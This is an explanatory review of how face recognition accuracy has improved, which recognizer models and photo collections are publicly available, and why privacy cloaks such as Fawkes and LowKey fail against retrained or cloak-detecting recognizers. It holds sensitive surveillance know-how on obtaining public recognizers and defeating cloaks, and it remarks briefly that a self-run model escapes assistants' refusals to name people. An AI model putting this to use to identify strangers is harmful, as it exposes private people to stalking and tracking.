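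Nobody outside the companies can say how much each of these changes contributed. NIST can't see inside the programs and doesn't know which photographs the developers trained them on, so its account of the causes is based on conversations with the developers.

The more accurate software was no harder to run. The most accurate program of 2014 stored about 2.5 kilobytes per face, and the best of late 2018 stored about 1.6. Preparing one photograph took between 20 milliseconds and one second on one core of a processor from around 2016. At one second each, an operator could recompute a gallery of 12 million photographs in about 139 days on one core, or about 1.4 days on a hundred. NIST (2019) noted that police could reopen unsolved cases, because a search that had once failed might now succeed.

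### Snapshots, kiosks and video

Face recognition programs make the fewest errors on portraits that an attendant took of someone facing the camera, but people rarely post such pictures. The closest NIST's tests came to the pictures people do post was a set of "wild" images, which photojournalists and amateurs took and NIST gathered from the internet. In the October 2018 results, the eight programs that NIST compared failed to rank the right person first in 3.3% to 8.8% of searches with these images, against 0.3% to 1.1% with mugshots. With a threshold set for an FPIR of 0.01, they missed 30.6% to 38.1% of people in the wild images and at most 2.8% in the mugshots.

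In 2018, then, an unprotected ordinary snapshot had roughly a one in three chance of escaping an automatic search. The six image sets in the 2021 report no longer include the wild images, which are the closest to what people post online, so that series ended just as recognizers were improving fastest.

Kiosk photographs are the hardest to match of the still pictures that replaced the earlier test images. They come from airport machines, similar to cash dispensers, that registered travellers use, and the cameras were not designed for face recognition. Grother and colleagues found that even the more accurate programs often had error rates above 20%, mainly because part of the face was outside the picture or the traveller was looking down.

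Accuracy on side views has improved much faster. In 2018, a few programs could match side views to a gallery of frontal photos about as well as the best software of 2010 had matched frontal photos to each other. By April 2025, Klare reported, several programs ranked the right person first in about 95% of such searches in a gallery of 1.6 million. Their miss rate of about 5% was close to the 4.1% that the best software of 2013 achieved on mostly frontal mugshots. A side view therefore offered about as much protection in 2025 as a frontal view had in 2013, at least under police lighting.

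Face recognition in surveillance video has also become much more accurate. NIST tested it in 2015 and again in 2024, when 11 developers submitted 31 programs. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best results from the two years on the same footage, with thresholds set to allow the same number of false alarms.

| Scene | People in gallery | False alarms allowed | Best missed, 2015 | Best missed, 2024 |
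|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Television journalism | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The false alarms are totals for all the footage, which ran to 48 hours in the concourse. NIST counted a person as found if the software recognized them at any moment in a clip, which is also the right measure for someone hoping to walk past a camera anonymously. The arena result implies a halving time of about three years, and the television journalism result implies about five and a half. The 2024 figures are coarse because the samples were small, with only 50 actors in the arena and 50 in the concourse. Television remained hard because the celebrities often turn away from the camera and their gallery pictures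 were also uncontrolled.

Distance still protects people from face recognition. A separate test used a long lens, willing subjects and a gallery of 48,000. Recognition was possible at 300 metres, even when moving air distorted the picture, but it was much less accurate at 650 metres and beyond.

Face recognition software can match some photos that look poor to a person. Singal (2026) reported in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* that tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency found that low quality scores don't always predict a failed match. It may therefore be wrong to assume that a blurry photo is safe from face recognition because it looks bad or a quality checker rejects it.

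### Twins

Improvements in face recognition have not so far enabled it to tell identical twins apart reliably. In 2018, Grother and colleagues put one twin of each pair in a gallery of about 640,000 people and searched for the other. The second twin wasn't in the gallery, so any match to the first was an error. The five programs tested ranked the first twin at the top of the list in at least 99% of searches with identical twins and about two-thirds of searches with fraternal twins. Most of the fraternal pairs they told apart were a brother and a sister. The scores were often high enough to pass even a threshold set for an FPIR of 0.001.

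NIST now runs a separate test for telling twins apart, and NIST (2022) covers the problem using photographs from West Virginia University. Klare doubts that software will ever solve it and recommends checking other information in the record. A person with an identical twin therefore can't remove this weakness by protecting their own photographs, because the twin's unprotected pictures lead to the same family.

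### How long an old photograph stays useful

NIST's aging test also covered software from October 2018. It used 10.3 million newer photographs to search the earliest photographs of 3.1 million adults. The table shows the share of people that four of the programs in NIST (2019) missed, for the shortest and longest gaps between photographs.

| Program | Not first, up to 2 years | Not first, 14 to 18 years | Below threshold, up to 2 years | Below threshold, 14 to 18 years |
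|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Yitu | 0.6% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 20.1% |
| Microsoft | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 25.9% |
| Cogent | 0.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 42.1% |

The threshold here corresponds to a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.001. For an investigator who looks at the top of a list, a portrait more than fourteen years old was almost as good as a new one with NEC's software, and only slightly worse with the others. An automatic system was far more sensitive to age. It would have missed about two in five people with Cogent's program and about one in 37 with NEC's. Both programs date from the same year, so the choice of software had a larger effect than a decade and a half of aging.

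Better software also made old photographs more useful. For the longest gap between photographs, the best program failed to rank the right person first in 1.6% of searches in June 2018 and 0.4% four months later. The later rate was slightly lower than the June program's rate for photographs taken two to four years apart. In the 2021 results, an 18-year gap raised every program's miss rate far more than enlarging the gallery from 640,000 people to 12 million did.

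The test used only police portraits of adults, so it can't show how long a picture of a child stays useful for recognition. In more recent slides, Grother lists children among the remaining causes of error, along with injury, very poor image quality and long-term aging. A parent who posts a picture of a four-year-old can expect growth to protect the child more than aging protects an adult, but these results don't measure how much more.

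### Slower progress or exhausted tests

Klare asked in 2025 whether progress in face recognition was slowing or whether some of the tests had become too easy. He describes error rates as falling exponentially from 2017 to 2022 and linearly since 2023. An exponential fall cuts the error rate by the same fraction each year, while a linear fall cuts it by the same amount. A linear fall is not by itself evidence of a slowdown, because a straight line eventually reaches zero and an exponential curve never does. The stronger evidence is that yearly improvements on several kinds of photograph have become very small.

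For mugshots, the explanation that the test has too few errors left to measure further progress is convincing. The lowest miss rate in NIST (2019) was 0.038%, or 58 misses in 154,549 searches. Halving it would have required getting 29 more searches right, and some of the 58 misses involved pictures of objects or photos with the wrong name attached. Klare suspects that the one-to-one test also allows too many wrong matches, typically one in a million pairs of strangers. He wants NIST to report results at one in 10 million or one in 100 million, where the leading programs might still differ. His company would benefit from a harder ranking, but the one-to-many results support him, because error rates were still falling in those tests, which use much stricter thresholds.

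Kiosk photographs are the best evidence on the other side. Error rates on that test were above 20% in 2021, which left plenty of room for improvement, yet errors fell only 1.3-fold in about three years. A likelier reason than an exhausted test is that the pictures lack information. If the frame cuts off someone's chin and mouth, even a better recognizer has only the rest of the face to work with, whereas a head turned to the side still shows half the face in full detail, which a recognizer can learn to use. NIST hasn't tested this explanation directly, but it fits both the contrast between kiosks and side views and the sharp loss of accuracy beyond 650 metres.

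## Finding out which face recognition models anyone can use

Most of the error rates NIST publishes are for software that outsiders can't copy. In the 2018 round, NIST tested entries from 45 developers, only one of them a university. A stalker or a curious neighbour can't get those programs, but he can use a public model, a recognizer whose weights (the numbers a network learns in training) anyone can download, whatever uses the licence permits. How long a protection works against him therefore depends on how good public models are and how far they trail the best commercial ones.

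### Published methods and the first free models

Outsiders can rebuild a recognizer once they have its network design, its loss function and the photographs used to train it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ordered the recognizers in their experiments by the date when all three had been published. Google described FaceNet in 2015 but released neither its weights nor its training photographs, according to *Resnet V1 trained by David Sandberg*, a documentation page from the Swiss research institute Idiap.

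FaceNet's training compares three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of a stranger. The network is penalized unless the first photograph's embedding is closer to the second's than to the stranger's by a set margin. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) explains that many random trios teach the network very little, so developers had to search for difficult ones. ArcFace's reference directions made that search unnecessary. Two later methods adapted ArcFace's idea to poor-quality photographs. MagFace (2021) uses the embedding's length as a measure of photograph quality. AdaFace (2022) adjusts the margin to the quality of each photograph, so that unrecognizable faces distort the training less.

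Programmers soon turned the published methods into free models. In 2017 David Sandberg released his own version of FaceNet, which Idiap measured at 99.2% on LFW. In February 2017 Davis King added a recognizer to dlib, his open-source software library, and reported 99.38% on LFW in *High Quality Face Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2017). Facebook's 2014 recognizer had scored 97.35%, so within three years anyone could download a higher-scoring one for free.

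These early models were trained on far fewer photographs than the companies' models. Carnegie Mellon's Satyalab developed OpenFace, another free recognizer, and its *Models and Accuracies* notes that the public datasets used for training were orders of magnitude smaller than industry's. Public datasets grew quickly after that.

### Photograph collections that outlived their withdrawal

| Collection | Released | Photographs | People | What happened to it |
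|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | 2016 | 10 million | 100,000 | Microsoft removed it in June 2019 |
| VGGFace2 | 2018 | 3.3 million | 9,131 | Its creators withdrew it |
| Glint360K | 2021 | 17 million | 360,000 | Researchers still used it in 2026 |
| WebFace260M | 2021 | 260 million | 4 million | Researchers still used its cleaned part, WebFace42M, in 2026 |

Larger training collections made public models more accurate even when the network stayed the same. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for 100-layer networks on the IJB-C benchmark, with thresholds that wrongly match one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. The network trained on MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, missed 3.97% of true pairs. The one trained on Glint360K missed 2.45%, and the one trained on WebFace42M missed 2.30%. Kim and colleagues see the gains levelling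 off at around 42 million photographs.

Kim and colleagues say MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2 were withdrawn for lack of consent. But Microsoft told the Financial Times that it removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", according to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020). By then a group at Imperial College London was offering a cleaned version, with the faces already detected and aligned, as training data for a competition, along with models trained on it. MagFace came out in March 2021, 21 months after Microsoft took the collection down, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used a version of MagFace trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

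Researchers disagree about how much MS-Celeb-1M was used after its withdrawal. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), an earlier investigation found it widely available on file-sharing sites and in derived collections, and hundreds of papers used it and another withdrawn collection in the months after their retraction. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that a December 2022 search found only four GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M, compared with 21 found by earlier researchers. But the search relied on the collection's original name, so it would probably have missed projects that used a renamed derivative such as MS1MV2.

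The derivatives are still in use. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) merged WebFace42M, Glint360K, MS1MV2 and MegaFace into a pool of about 70 million photographs, then selected 99,928 photographs of 2,069 people for a new benchmark of de-identification methods. Microsoft had removed its dataset seven years earlier, and the University of Washington had also stopped distributing MegaFace.

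Removing one collection also does little to protect people who appear in another. Dai and colleagues searched WebFace42M for the 93,431 people in MS1MV3, a later, cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, and found probable matches for 88.6% of them. Part of the overlap exists because the newer collection started from a list of names partly taken from the older one.

### Packages that need no training

A searcher doesn't have to train a model. InsightFace, a project that developed around ArcFace, distributes ready-to-use packages that contain a detector, an aligner and a recognizer. The software automatically downloads one of these packages, the 326-megabyte buffalo_l, according to InsightFace's list of models. Its recognizer is a 50-layer network trained on images of 600,000 people from the WebFace collection. A larger package, antelopev2, uses a 100-layer network trained on Glint360K. InsightFace's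 *Enterprise Face & Person AI* reports more than 20.5 million downloads of the Python software, though that figure probably includes many repeat installations.

A second popular package, DeepFace, shares its name with Facebook's 2014 model but is unrelated to the company. It provides ten recognizers, including ArcFace, FaceNet and dlib's, and can search a folder of photographs with one line of code. Its developer publishes the accuracy he measured for each model next to the accuracy that the model's creators reported.

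| Recognizer | Reported by its creators | Measured in the DeepFace package |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (512 numbers per face) | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| dlib | 99.3% | 96.8% |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| GhostFaceNet | 99.7% | 93.3% |

ArcFace's error rate rises from 0.5% in its published results to 3.3% in the package. The developer attributes this to differences in how the package detects and prepares faces, and says he had to use rebuilt versions of some models because they came without their original weights. A casual searcher may therefore get much lower accuracy than a model's published score. Relying on that lower accuracy for privacy is risky, because the same searcher can switch to a better detector by changing one setting.

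Computing power is a small obstacle. Kim and colleagues report that a 50-layer recognizer processes over 1,400 faces per second on an Nvidia 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020. At that speed, one card would process a gallery of 12 million aligned faces in about 2.4 hours and a gallery of 3 billion in about 25 days. Detecting and aligning the faces takes extra time.

More good public models are available in 2026, but ArcFace remains the usual reference point. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) tests compressed photographs with four public models: antelopev2's ArcFace, LVFace, TopoFR and EdgeFace. EdgeFace, the smallest, is designed for small devices and has about 1.77 million weights, roughly a twenty-fifth as many as a 50-layer network.

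### What the licences allow

A package can have separate licence terms for its code, its weights and its training photographs. The code is usually under the MIT licence, a common open-source licence that allows use for any purpose, but this alone doesn't determine whether a company may use the recognizer.

| Model or package | Code | Weights | May a business use the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsightFace's buffalo_l and antelopev2 | MIT | Non-commercial research only | Only with a separate commercial licence |
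| dlib's 2017 model | Open source | Public domain | Yes |
| AdaFace | MIT | MIT | Yes, unless restrictions on the training photographs apply |
| EdgeFace | BSD, also permissive | BSD | Yes, with the same doubt |
| DeepFace package | MIT | Each model keeps its own terms | Depends on the model |

The doubt about training photographs comes from the terms on MS1MV2. InsightFace limits both the data and any models trained on it to non-commercial research. UniFace, a collection of 62 face-analysis files that carefully lists their licences, includes recognizers that an MIT-licensed project trained on MS1MV2. Its maintainers conclude that the research-only restriction clearly covers those weights. They list AdaFace as permissively licensed, but *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) includes versions of AdaFace trained on MS1MV2 and MS1MV3. If the maintainers' reasoning about the other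 recognizers is right, an MIT label doesn't settle whether those versions can be used commercially either.

dlib's model is the clearest case of free commercial use. King trained it on about 3 million faces of 7,485 people, roughly half from two research collections and the rest largely from pictures he had scraped himself. He placed the weights in the public domain, and face_recognition's *face recognition models* passes them on under the same terms. King could give up his own rights in the weights, but he couldn't consent on behalf of the people in the photographs. Their privacy claims don't depend on the licence.

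### What a research-only licence can prevent

Businesses that operate in public do respect InsightFace's restriction. In *Unfortunately, this is non commercial usage only*, a comment on an image-generation model's page, ostris pointed out that the model couldn't carry a permissive licence because it relied on InsightFace. The model's developers, InstantX, agreed and said they planned to switch to recognizers that allow commercial use. In *Commercial authorization request for IP-Adapter-FaceID with licensed InsightFace models*, the developer of an unreleased product asked for permission to use a similar model and planned to buy the InsightFace licence separately. Such developers have customers and a reputation to protect, and a rights holder can find them.

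A private searcher has no such exposure, because the package runs on his own computer and no one else sees which faces he searches for. The software downloads buffalo_l without requiring him to state a purpose. UniFace's copy of the weights can be downloaded without an account, and UniFace's software switches to that copy automatically if the main download site is unreachable.

Copies also spread beyond the licensor's control. Immich, software for running a private photo library at home, has its own hosted copies of antelopev2 and buffalo_l, both with InsightFace's licence attached. Another user has duplicated the buffalo_l copy, according to Immich's *buffalo_l*. Brogan stored the package's files in 2022 in *faro_model_zoo*, a repository at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. These uses may all be legitimate, but if InsightFace withdrew the weights, the copies would remain and work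 as well as the original.

A research-only licence therefore restrains companies selling a product much more effectively than it restrains an individual, a criminal or a foreign agency. This evidence fits the EDPB's view that a contract clause is a weaker barrier than a legal ban. Anyone estimating how long a protection will last should assume that a private searcher has every model ever available for download, including those since withdrawn.

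### How far public models trail commercial ones

No one has published a series of dated results comparing downloadable models with the best commercial software on the same NIST test, so any estimate of how far the downloadable models lag behind has to rely on indirect evidence.

The best comparison is in *WebFace260M* (2021), which describes training a 200-layer ArcFace network on WebFace42M and submitting it to NIST's one-to-one test, where it ranked third of 430 entries. The paper also gives the share of true pairs that each of the top three missed.

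| Photographs | DeepGlint (1st) | VisionLabs (2nd) | WebFace team (3rd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 0.27% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| Mugshot | 0.33% | 0.29% | 0.28% |
| Visa against border | 0.43% | 0.35% | 0.46% |
| Border | 0.84% | 0.64% | 0.88% |
| Taken in uncontrolled settings | 3.01% | 3.06% | 3.03% |

The team had the lowest rate of the three on mugshots, and *WebFace260M* (2022), a later version of the paper, reports that it placed second among all entries for mugshots taken at least twelve years apart. When comparing visa photographs with border photographs, the team missed 1.3 times as many people as VisionLabs. The industry would have closed such a gap in five to nine months at the pace of 2013 to 2018, when error rates halved every 13 to 22 months. It would take about two years at the slower recent pace that Klare's comparison implies for the same type of photograph. In April 2021,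 InsightFace's developers also announced that they had placed fourth in the one-to-one test.

In 2021, a skilled group using published methods and a research dataset was between a few months and two years behind the leaders. A searcher couldn't download the trained network, so he would have had to obtain the photographs and train it himself, following the method in the paper. The network also took about 1.3 seconds per photograph, whereas the recognizers in ready-made packages are smaller and faster.

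Packaged models are probably further behind than their benchmark scores suggest. Dai and colleagues tested the recognizer in buffalo_l on people from MS1MV3. At a threshold that wrongly matched one in a million pairs of strangers, it missed 4.43% of pairs of photographs of the same person. They then removed everyone who seemed to appear in WebFace42M, the source of the recognizer's training photographs, and merged duplicate identities. Among the roughly 10,100 people left, the miss rate rose to 29.06%. The miss rate of their own larger model rose from 1.38% to 19.14%. Removing the same number of people at random made almost no difference.

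About half of the increase for the larger model came from a higher threshold. After training, two different people from the training set rarely get a high score against each other, so a test full of such people makes a low threshold look safe. The larger model's threshold was 0.34 with the overlapping people and 0.53 without them, and many true matches score between the two. The rest of the increase arose because photographs of people outside the training set are harder to match even at the same threshold.

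Being outside the training collections may protect people much less against someone who looks through a ranked list. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used no threshold. The recognizer ranked the right person first in 79.7% of searches for people named in its training list and 75.7% of searches for others.

The lag may have grown since 2021. The largest public collection that Kim and colleagues list dates from that year, and commercial error rates have continued to fall. But if NIST's border photographs haven't changed much, the WebFace team's 2021 entry would still rank in the top third. It missed 0.88% of true pairs on those photographs, while the program that ranked 112th of more than 350 in March 2026 missed 1.08% at the same nominal false match rate.

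Two years is a reasonable planning estimate of how far a capable individual lags behind the commercial leaders. The true lag could be shorter or longer, but for someone relying on a protection, overestimating it is more dangerous. A cloak can fail even sooner, because a public model only has to make different mistakes from the ones the cloak exploits.

### Face search services

Anyone with buffalo_l can search their own photographs and any others they collect, but identifying a stranger takes a huge gallery, which face search services sell access to. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that companies that scrape the web have sold such systems to police forces and private individuals.

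Clearview AI sells mainly to police, and its software has performed well in independent tests. Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle* reports that in its first NIST entry, in October 2021, Clearview had the second-highest match rate on photographs taken in uncontrolled settings and came 11th on mugshots. That was a one-to-one test, although Clearview's customers search a gallery. A month later, it came second in the one-to-many test on visa photographs compared with kiosk photographs when no threshold applied, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview joins leaders in NIST face biometrics accuracy testing*. Police with access to Clearview were therefore using software close to the best commercial systems, with negligible lag.

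Galleries have also grown since 2021, when Clearview's had 3 billion pictures. Kim and colleagues cite a report of a database with 50 billion faces, the largest known by 2025. A larger gallery is more likely to include a given person, but it also contains more lookalikes, so a service of that size needs either a very strict threshold or someone to sort through the top results.

PimEyes, a subscription website, lets the public search the open web with a photograph of a face. Its users need no technical skill, and if the company installs a better face recognition model, every subscriber gets the improvement at the next search. An estimate of how long a privacy protection will work against an ordinary stranger should therefore cover these services as well as downloadable models, subject to any legal limits on them.

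### Chat assistants, cameras and glasses

General AI models that accept pictures can also compare faces. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* tested 35 open general-purpose models on five face benchmarks alongside ArcFace and AdaFace, two models built for face recognition. The main results include only the general models that came close to those two, so many of the 35 evidently didn't. The paper also combined the dedicated models with three commercial assistants, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok-4. Newer versions of all three have since appeared, so the 2025 results probably understate what assistants can do in 2026.

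Companies commonly train their assistants not to name private people in photographs. This protects people from casual users of that product for as long as the company keeps the rule, but not from someone who runs a model on their own computer. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed how easily a general model can be turned into a face recognizer. They took CLIP, a model for matching pictures with text that OpenAI had released in January 2021, and trained it further on two public face collections. The resulting model recognized people despite LowKey, a cloaking tool from the same month. Because CLIP outputs embeddings and doesn't hold conversations, there was no refusal to get around.

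With camera glasses, people can search for the faces of strangers they see in public. In 2024, two Harvard students demonstrated this by sending video from Meta's glasses to a computer that looked up faces on PimEyes. They chose not to release their software. The glasses supplied only the pictures, and the identification came from PimEyes. Camera glasses make it easier to photograph someone up close without being noticed, and even a person who has cloaked every picture of themselves online has no control over those photographs.

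The owner of fixed cameras can recognize a known set of people without an outside service. InsightFace sells server software that runs on ordinary computers and continuously searches camera feeds against a gallery. Another of its products matches people by their bodies when no face match is available, so a camera owner may still be able to track someone who hides their face.

### Whether public models should stay public

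Public models let people check claims they would otherwise have to trust. Parlayıcı and colleagues needed working recognizers and publicly released evaluation code to discover that published protection rates depended on unrealistic image preparation. They also fixed part of the problem by adjusting cloaks to allow for the alignment step, which raised protection by 24 to 58 percentage points on recognizers they hadn't tuned against and on a commercial system.

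Outsiders can study errors in the same way. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) tested how sunglasses in the new photograph affect searches, using ArcFace and AdaFace models trained on Glint360K. The researchers balanced the numbers of men and women in the gallery so that a difference in gallery size wouldn't be mistaken for a difference between the sexes. Accuracy fell in a similar pattern with both models. A company that sells its software can refuse access for such a study or allow only a few searches.

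The argument against open release is that a stalker can use the same files just as well, and that a release is permanent. Some researchers would restrict access to address this. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), a critique of a large collection of scraped images and captions, opposes withdrawing such collections because withdrawal makes them harder for researchers to examine, and recommends stricter licences instead. The history of MS-Celeb-1M supports the paper's opposition to withdrawal, since the collection kept circulating afterwards. But InsightFace's weights have also spread widely, despite a strict licence. Controlled access, where researchers submit tests and the model stays on its owner's computers, would prevent copying but would also give the owner some control over which tests are run.

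The argument over open access is strongest for new models, because closing access to existing ones would achieve little. Copies are everywhere, and police suppliers have their own. A new public model helps developers design protections for photographs that people haven't posted yet, but it also exposes photographs that are already online. Open access therefore does the most harm to people who relied on an early protection and the most good for people who are still deciding what to post.

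## Working out whether a protection can be updated after publication

Developers can tune their next cloak against each new public model, but a photograph that someone copied last year still has the old cloak. How long a cloak lasts therefore depends on who can still make changes after the picture is online.

### How Fawkes and LowKey misplace a face

Fawkes came from a group at the University of Chicago. As Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fawkes*, the software first picks a decoy, a person from a public dataset whose embeddings are very different from the user's. It then pairs each of the user's photographs with one of the decoy's and adjusts the pixels in small steps to

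minimise distance( *f*(cloaked photograph), *f*(decoy's photograph) ), with visible change below a fixed budget

Here *f* is a recognizer on the user's computer, and the budget limits how different the picture may look to a person. Friends still recognize the user in the picture, but *f* gives it an embedding close to the decoy's, so it won't match later camera pictures of her.

The trainer probably uses a different recognizer from the one used to make the cloak, and the cloak's effect often doesn't carry over. Shan and colleagues uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one member of their team to three commercial services and searched with 32 uncloaked ones. Cloaks made with an ordinary recognizer defeated every search on Microsoft's service, 34% of those on Amazon's and none on Face++, a Chinese service. The team then trained its recognizer on slightly altered pictures to harden it, and cloaks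 made with the hardened version defeated every search on all three services.

LowKey followed in January 2021. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, dispensed with the decoy. Their software pushes the embedding as far as it can from the original, in any direction, and does so for four recognizers at once:

maximise the average over the four of ½ ( |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)|² + |*f*(*x*) − *f*(blurred *x′*)|² ) − α × visible difference between *x* and *x′*

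The original photograph is *x*, the cloaked one is *x′*, and α sets the penalty for visible changes. Each *f* includes detecting, aligning and cropping the face, so the cloak has to survive those steps. The blurred copy forces the software to make broad, smooth changes, which a noise filter can't easily remove.

Cherepanova and colleagues objected that Fawkes's perfect scores came from a gallery of only 50 pictures. They tested both tools on photographs of 530 celebrities and cloaked every gallery picture of 100 of them. When testing Amazon's service, they added up to a million pictures of other people. The table shows how often searches for cloaked people succeeded.

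| Service and measure | No cloak | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, right person first | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, right person in top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, right person first | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Fawkes made almost no difference against someone who reads down a list of 50 candidates. That result comes from LowKey's developers, who were testing a rival tool but used the Fawkes group's own code at its strongest setting.

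### A game in which the user commits first

Neither test measured what happens when the trainer changes recognizers later. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe that situation as a game in rounds. In each round, the user cloaks some new photographs and posts them. The trainer copies them, adds them to everything copied earlier and builds a recognition system with any method known by then. The trainer then uses the system to try to identify the user in an uncloaked photograph, perhaps from a security camera. Both parties may change their methods between rounds.

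The trainer has a large advantage because he can choose which pictures to use. Suppose a woman posts pictures with cloak A in 2021 and switches to a better cloak, B, in 2023. In 2024 the trainer obtains a recognizer that defeats A but not B. He can build her gallery entry from the 2021 pictures alone, so she is identifiable even if cloak B is perfect. Cloak A has to work against every recognizer developed while her 2021 face still resembles her current one.

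The trainer of a face recognition model knows more than the person using a cloaking tool. A tool meant for the public has to be easy to obtain, so the trainer can run it too. The user can't run the trainer's recognizer and may never learn whether the cloak worked.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reject the common description of cloaking as an arms race, because a better cloak can protect only pictures that haven't been posted yet. They accept that developers can always make a new cloak for a new recognizer. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues likewise expect cloaking to carry over to future systems, because a decade of redesign hasn't removed the weakness that cloaks exploit. But they also note that the owner fixes the alteration at release and can't improve it afterwards, so their optimism doesn't extend to pictures already online.

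### Training a recognizer on cloaked pictures

A trainer who knows about a cloaking tool doesn't have to wait for better technology to get around it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this with FaceScrub, which has more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. They treated 70% of each person's pictures as posted online and kept the rest as uncloaked test pictures. They cloaked every posted picture of one celebrity, who stood in for the tool's user, and none of the other 529 celebrities' pictures. The system identified each test picture as the person in the gallery photograph with the closest embedding. The researchers repeated each experiment with 20 different celebrities as the user and averaged the error rate, the share of the user's test pictures that the system attributed to someone else.

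The first recognizer tested was WebFace, named after its training collection. It made errors on 55% to 77% of the test pictures of cloaked users, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people without cloaks. The cloaks worked, but even at a 77% error rate, a user photographed five times would have about a 73% chance of at least one correct match, if the results were independent.

The researchers then ran the cloaking tools on public pictures of 265 of the celebrities and trained the recognizer to give the cloaked and clean versions similar embeddings. Afterwards, its error rate for cloaked users it hadn't trained on was no higher than for anyone else. *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, an ICLR Blogposts commentary on the work, puts the error rates after retraining at 5% to 8%. The retraining took 500 steps of 32 pictures each, or 16,000 pictures, compared with the millions used to train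 a recognizer from scratch. It needed so few partly because the researchers started from a version of WebFace that the Fawkes group had already hardened.

This result bears on a dispute from the month after Fawkes came out. Clearview AI's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, had suggested that his company could use Fawkes to improve its own recognizer. Ben Zhao, one of the Fawkes developers, replied through the University of Chicago's computer science department that this wouldn't work, because Clearview couldn't know which of its scraped photographs were cloaked. The experiment shows that whoever trains the recognizer doesn't need to know. They can make cloaked copies of pictures they know are clean, and what the recognizer learns from them carries over to strangers' photographs cloaked with the same tool.

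Shan and colleagues had already seen a partial version of this effect. When they gave the trainer a recognizer hardened much more heavily than the user's, protection fell to 64%. They restored it to 100% by allowing more visible changes to the picture. A user can make those changes before posting a picture, but not to pictures already posted when the trainer changes recognizers.

Trainers can also detect cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small image classifier on pictures of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. For both Fawkes at its strongest setting and LowKey, it found 99.8% of the cloaked pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked. A classifier trained only on Fawkes pictures detected LowKey pictures just as well, but one trained on LowKey pictures found only 44% of Fawkes pictures. A trainer could use such a detector to discard cloaked photographs. Police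 could also use it to single out people who had tried to hide.

A company might hesitate to use a cloak-resistant recognizer if it were less accurate for people who don't use cloaks. The researchers avoided this trade-off by combining two recognizers. MagFace, the more accurate one, handled every search, and the cloak-resistant one took over only when MagFace's best match was weak. They set the threshold so that fewer than 2% of clean pictures needed both. This works because Fawkes and LowKey move the user's gallery pictures away from all real faces, so MagFace finds only a weak match for a clean photograph of that user. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace on ordinary searches and kept most of the second recognizer's resistance to cloaks.

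This shows that companies could retrain on cloaked pictures at little cost, not that they have. The closest real-world example came in early 2021, when Microsoft's service stopped being fooled by some of the Fawkes group's images. Emily Wenger, one of the developers, said in *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*, an MIT Technology Review article, that the group didn't know why. Microsoft might have changed its software for other reasons. The group released an update that worked against the service again, and the University of Chicago described the contest as a "cat-and-mouse arms race". The update could not change the pictures that people had already posted.

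### Whether waiting is enough

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that a trainer who has never heard of cloaking can simply wait for better recognizers. They tested seven recognizers, from oldest to newest: FaceNet, WebFace, VGG-Face, Celeb1M, ArcFace, MagFace and their own adaptation of CLIP.

| Tool | Released | Recognizers it misled | Recognizers it failed to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
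| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | WebFace, which its developers had tuned it on | The other six |
| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | Celeb1M (tuned on), WebFace, FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | MagFace, adapted CLIP |
| LowKey | January 2021 | All except CLIP | Adapted CLIP |

The July 2020 version of Fawkes failed against MagFace, but it also failed against ArcFace and three other recognizers that were already years old when it came out. It gave users weak protection from the first day because it never worked against any recognizer except the one it was tuned on. Its failure therefore doesn't show how quickly a working cloak becomes less effective.

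Fawkes 1.0 did much better, with an error rate of 100% on Celeb1M and good results on the other older recognizers. But MagFace had come out a month earlier, so a trainer who used the newest published method in April 2021 could have ignored the cloak immediately. Careful developers could have found this problem before release by testing against current software.

LowKey is the best candidate for a protection that worked and then failed. It misled every dedicated face recognizer in the test, including MagFace, which appeared two months after LowKey. It failed only against a recognizer that the researchers had adapted from CLIP, using training software that dates from July 2021, six months after LowKey. The researchers knew of no face recognition system that used CLIP.

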